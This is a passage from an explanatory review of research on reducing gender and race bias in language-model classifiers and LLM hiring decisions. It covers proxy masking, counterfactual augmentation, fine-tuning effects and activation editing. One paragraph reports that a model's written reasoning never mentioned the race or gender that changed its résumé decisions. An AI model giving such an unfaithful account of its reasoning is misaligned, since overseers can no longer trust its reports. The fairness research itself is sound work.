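The network trained on scrubbed biographies also gave more weight to the word "women" than the one trained on complete biographies. When it processed complete biographies, it gave much more weight to "she" as well, although "she" had never appeared in its training biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the ready-made word vectors the network started from, which already contained information about "she". These attention weights don't directly measure a word's effect on the answer, but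 they suggest that methods like TagDebias, which train a model on edited text and then use it on ordinary text, may have the same problem.

### Masking the proxies as well

Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don’t Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, tried to remove the proxies along with the group terms. Their method, D-Bias, measures how often a word w appears together with a group term g, compared with what chance would produce:

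nPMI(w, g) = ln[P(w, g) / (P(w) · P(g))] / (−ln P(w, g)).

The score is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if they always occur together. For example, if 460 of 1,000 biographies are of women, and "husband" appears in 38 of those and 2 of the men's, the score for "husband" with female pronouns is ln[0.038/(0.04 × 0.46)] / (−ln 0.038) = 0.22. If "patients" appears in 92 women's biographies and 108 men's, its score is 0. D-Bias replaces every word that scores above a chosen threshold with a mask, then fine-tunes BERT on the masked text.

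The gap in the table is the root mean square of the gaps in true positive rates across the 28 occupations in Bias in Bios.

| Biographies used for training | Accuracy | Gap, in points | Correlation of gap with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.0% | 14.5 | 0.82 |
| Group terms masked | 85.9% | 10.3 | 0.72 |
| Group terms and proxies masked | 84.4% | 8.8 | 0.73 |
| Random 30 per cent of words masked | 85.4% | 11.0 | 0.74 |

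Masking the group terms removed 29 per cent of the gap, and masking the proxies as well removed 39 per cent. The second step lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, probably because many proxies also describe the work. For example, "software" and "computers" occur more often in men's biographies, but they are also among the best clues that someone is a software engineer.

The random-masking control did surprisingly well. Panda and colleagues say they ran their experiments on scrubbed biographies, so the control may have lacked names and pronouns too. If so, random masking added nothing to scrubbing; otherwise, hiding random parts of the text accounts for much of the improvement.

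The results on toxic comments were very different. Panda and colleagues tested BERT on invented sentences containing 50 identity terms, and the untreated model flagged nearly every harmless sentence with "gay" or "homosexual". Averaged over all the terms, the false positive rate was 7.3 per cent without treatment, 7.7 per cent after masking the identity terms and 1.8 per cent after masking the proxies too. For "gay", the paper gives two different figures for the reduced rate, 18 and 38 per cent.

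Their explanation is that BERT learned in pretraining to predict "gay" from the insults around it, and those insults from "gay". Fine-tuning on comments that contain the insults can therefore teach the model to treat "gay" as toxic, even if the script has masked "gay" in those comments.

### Implicit bias words

A co-occurrence search finds words that often appear with a group term, whether or not they affect the model's answers. In *Data-Centric Explainable Debiasing for Improving Fairness in Pre-trained Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2024) instead look for what they call implicit bias words, whose influence changes with the gender of the person described.

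Li and colleagues first make male and female versions of each training text with ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "Mary" and "John". They use integrated gradients, a technique that gradually moves the input from blank vectors to the real text and adds up each word's effect on the classifier's score along the way. If "delicate" adds 0.30 to a film review's score in the female version and 0.10 in the male one, the word's bias score is 0.20. To make these differences easier to find, they repeat the search several times with a very small BERT that they train to be more biased each time.

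They do not delete the words they find. The script uses them to decide which texts matter most when it fine-tunes the final model with the loss

L = L(task) + γ · mean of D · JSD(p_f, p_m).

Here p_f and p_m are the model's predictions for the female and male versions. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the predictions are and is zero when they are identical. D is higher for texts with more implicit bias words, and γ is 10.

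On Bias in Bios, when group terms were swapped, ordinary BERT changed its answer 6.2 times for every 100 times it kept it. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) lowered that figure to 4.6, and the new method lowered it to 2.7. The best of the other methods tested reached 3.75.

Despite the method's aim, this test measures only the effect of the explicit group terms. A model that marked down everyone from a women's college would get a perfect score, because both versions of a biography name the same college. Unlike plain CDA, the method also uses a loss that directly penalises the differences the test counts. The main experiments never weight all texts equally, so it is hard to tell how much the implicit bias words contribute.

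The words from film reviews include some that could plausibly carry a gender stereotype, such as "sensual", "rude" and "physician", but also "ireland", "stick" and "scratches". Li and colleagues also told two generative models, T5 and LLaMA-7B, to pay less attention to the words. In the biography cases where the models had answered differently for men and women, this made the answers agree 69 per cent of the time for T5 and 55 per cent for LLaMA-7B. But only 24 and 21 per cent of the matching answers were correct, so the models mostly gave the same wrong occupation for either gender.

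### What lasts through fine-tuning

Reducing bias in a pretrained model benefits the programs built on it only if the reduction lasts through fine-tuning. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this by changing RoBERTa in several ways before fine-tuning it on biographies or Wikipedia comments. They added random noise to its word vectors, removed the gender direction from its representations, and in one case skipped pretraining.

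None of this made much difference to the biography classifier's bias. Without pretraining, its accuracy fell from 86.3 to 80.4 per cent, but the gaps between men and women were much the same. After the gender direction was removed, its true positive rate for surgeons was still 1.3 times as high for men as for women. In a regression, a 10 per cent rise in the share of women in an occupation went with a 6.5 per cent rise in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates. Lowering the pretrained model's bias by as much as the treatment did for nurses went with a change of only 0.5 per cent in that ratio.

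Pretraining may still matter. When Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation, the pattern of gaps also stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94 between the gaps before and after. The experiment with toxic comments suggests that either pretraining or the fine-tuning data can be enough to produce a bias, so removing just one source will seem useless. A pretrained model kept its pattern of bias after they deleted every identity term from the fine-tuning comments, and a model without pretraining learned the same pattern from even a few comments containing the terms. Only a model with neither pretraining nor identity terms in its fine-tuning comments lost the pattern, with a correlation of 0.09.

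But these correlations compare the pattern of the gaps and not their sizes, so an edit that halved every gap would still give a correlation of 1. In the pretrained toxicity model, 10 per cent fewer mentions of an identity term went with a 7.2 per cent lower false positive rate, so deleting the terms was of some use. Panda and colleagues' results also show that masking group terms clearly helps a pretrained model on biographies.

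Steed and colleagues also used biographies without pronouns, so a pretrained link between "she" and "nurse" had little chance to affect the results. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) kept the pronouns in one test in *How Far Can It Go?*. They took the BERT and ALBERT models that Webster and colleagues had pretrained on swapped text, and fine-tuned them on biographies from the seven most female and seven most male occupations. The last column of the table gives the average change in the classifier's probability for an occupation when only the group terms in a biography change.

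| BERT's pretraining text | Biographies for fine-tuning | Gap in true positive rates, in points | Change after a swap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unedited | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary | Scrubbed | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary | Swapped copies added | 12.2 | 0.8 |
| Swapped | Unedited | 13.2 | 4.7 |
| Swapped | Scrubbed | 12.3 | 1.4 |
| Swapped | Swapped copies added | 11.6 | 0.7 |

Editing only the pretraining text barely changed the gap for BERT and slightly widened it for ALBERT. Swapping words at both stages gave the smallest gap in both models. This fits the idea that bias has two sources, but the gaps varied by two or three points between runs, so the differences could be due to chance.

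The table also gives the clearest evidence that proxies matter. Adding swapped biographies made the classifier 84 per cent less sensitive to group terms but shrank the gap between real men and women by only 10 per cent. Almost all of that gap must come from other differences between their biographies.

Swapping worked better for online comments about men or women, where the group terms are often the only sign of gender. Swapping words in the fine-tuning text reduced the difference in BERT's false positive rates between the two groups from 11.8 points to 6.5, and swapping at both stages reduced it to 3.8.

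Tokpo and colleagues also tested whether the treatments removed gender from the model or only hid it from the usual bias scores. They trained a simple classifier to separate the vectors of male and female words, then ran it on words such as "nurse" and "engineer". It assigned these words to their stereotyped gender 78 per cent of the time for ordinary BERT and 75 per cent for BERT pretrained on swapped text. The figure was 76 per cent for a method that removes the gender direction from the vectors, although the classifier's confidence was then barely above 50 per cent. Fine-tuning can amplify such faint information.

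Some treatments do last through further training. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes models that learned one task with a penalty for bias, then a second task without it. The penalty reduced bias in the second task, in tests that included hate speech detection, coreference and recognising occupations. It was applied during fine-tuning, and Steed and colleagues consider the result consistent with their own finding that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned before.

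### The cost for sentences about women

Most papers report that their edits hardly affect a model's general abilities. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2023) points out that general benchmarks contain few sentences about women, where an edit is most likely to reduce accuracy. If a tenth of a benchmark concerns women and accuracy on that tenth falls by 5 points, the overall score falls by only half a point.

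Kaneko and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with CDA on the nine tasks of GLUE, a standard benchmark of language understanding, and scored the sentences with female words separately. On the grammar task CoLA, the score fell by 1.36 points overall and by 3.42 on sentences with female words. CoLA has only 174 of these sentences, but the loss was larger for them in all nine tasks. In the largest task, which has 7,415 examples with female words, the score fell by 0.21 points overall and by 0.69 on those examples. In another test, the loss on gendered sentences grew as the researchers swapped a larger share of the training text. They suggest that sentences like "He gets pregnant" erase useful knowledge along with the stereotypes.

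The paper's counts of male words look wrong. It reports male words in 98 per cent of the examples in one task and in every example of another, perhaps because the search found "he" inside "the". A search with the same fault would find "her" inside "other", so many of the sentences counted as female may not have been about women. The harm to results on sentences about women could then be greater than the figures suggest.

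### Hiring tests of newer models

The classifiers above are small and learn from labelled biographies. An employer today is more likely to give a résumé to a general chatbot and ask whether to interview the applicant. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on real résumés with names that suggest a Black or White man or woman, along with instructions not to discriminate. The models showed almost no bias with a simple prompt. When the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of Meta's company culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviewing Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones. The largest gap in any test was 12 points, and every gap favoured Black over White applicants or women over men.

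The gap was also hard to predict. It disappeared when these three models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, and came back when the prompt limited acceptance to the top 10 per cent of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned either.

Models still showed bias when résumés had no names. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a university's alumni network to anonymous résumés, the models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. This is the opposite of the penalty for a Howard degree imagined earlier, but a script that removes names would miss either effect.

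An edit to the models' internal activations did work. At each layer, Karvonen and Marks found the direction u that separates the average activations for two groups, and the midpoint b between the two averages along it. They then replaced every activation v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

If the group averages along u are 1 and 3, for example, b is 2, and an activation of 2.8 along u becomes 2. The rest of the activation stays the same. The edit reduced the gaps in open models to under 2.5 points, usually under 1, and lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The researchers had found the directions using explicit signs of race and gender, but the edit also removed most of the preference for Howard and Morehouse. This suggests that the preference depended on the race the models inferred from the college and not just on the college's reputation.

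*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 Japanese résumés, and all five favoured women. Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, but removing the name eliminated nearly the whole effect. This seems to contradict the finding about names, but the experiment used matched résumés and signalled gender through pairs of names, so without the name the models had little else to infer gender from. Real men's and women's résumés also differ in other ways.

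One of those differences is wording. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. The versions differed in names, titles, pronouns and a few descriptions. A woman might be described as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and a man as a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, estimated each applicant's salary in the role of a regular recruiter or a senior expert with fairness training. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate in both roles, by 1.0 to 2.8 per cent.

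To separate the causes, Keita and colleagues gave 300 of the résumés the descriptions used for the other gender. The masculine descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role that they tested this way. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in four, where they accounted for about a third to three fifths of the total gap. Removing names, titles and pronouns would therefore leave a large part of the difference. Some of that remainder may be fair, since "technical lead" may describe a better-paid job than "people manager". Keita and colleagues also chose the descriptions to fit stereotypes, so the gap between real résumés could be smaller.

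A model can favour women in one decision and men in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same résumé and rated her as better qualified, but recommended lower pay for her, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar offered to the man. Results for race are less consistent. Keita and colleagues cite a large experiment in which a GPT model scored women higher but Black men lower, whereas Karvonen and Marks found a preference for Black applicants.

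### Edits aimed at the old stereotype

Many edits are based on the assumption that models underrate women for traditionally male jobs. If a model already favours women, the result depends on whether the edit treats the genders alike. Suppose a model recommends interviews for 46 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men with the same résumés. Fine-tuning on pairs of male and female résumés with the same correct decision pushes both figures towards the same value, whichever group was ahead. A one-way edit, like the change from masculine to feminine pronouns in the Pythia experiment, might raise the women's rate by 3 points and lower the men's by 3, doubling the gap from 6 points to 12.

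Even a balanced edit could backfire if it came too early in training. For example, stereotypes in the pretraining text might lower women's chances by 4 points and later training might raise them by 10, for a net advantage of 6. Balancing the pretraining text would remove the 4-point penalty and leave the full 10-point advantage. A developer who measured how strongly the pretrained model links men with engineering would report an improvement, even though the finished model would be more biased.

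This is only a possibility, because none of these studies establishes where the preference for women comes from. Karvonen and Marks suspected that it came from the language about diversity in Meta's company description, but the preference was about as strong after they removed that language. A fairer pretrained model might also need less correction, if the developer adjusts the later training to the model's behaviour. Either way, a test of an edit has to report which group the model favours, because the absolute size of a gap doesn't show its direction.

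Bias is harder to correct when a model gives women more job offers but lower pay, because an edit that made the model more favourable to women in general would narrow the pay gap but widen the hiring gap.

### The case for editing the text anyway

A defender of data edits can accept most of these findings and still argue for editing the text for the final task as well, because Steed and colleagues found that an early change to the model makes little difference later. Masking group terms in the biographies removed 29 per cent of BERT's gap and lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points. Panda and colleagues list two methods that remove gender from the model's representations, INLP and R-LACE. These left slightly larger gaps, at 11.3 and 11.5–11.7 points compared with 10.3 for masking, and lowered accuracy by about a point.

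Some of the remaining gap may not be bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that men and women in the same occupation may have different specialisms. If male surgeons more often repair knees and female surgeons more often treat breast cancer, and knee surgery is easier to recognise as surgery, a classifier with no information about gender would still identify a larger share of the men. Editing the group terms is unlikely to close that gap, which can still harm the women whom the classifier misses.

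Unlike changing a model's activations, editing text also requires no access to the model's internals. Karvonen and Marks could change activations only in open models, but an employer who uses a commercial chatbot can still edit every résumé before sending it. Deleting "Howard University" would hide a qualification, but replacing it with a type tag such as UNIVERSITY would show that the applicant has a degree and hide where it came from. The employer would lose any useful information about the quality of the course, and the alumni network or the city where the applicant studied might still reveal the university.
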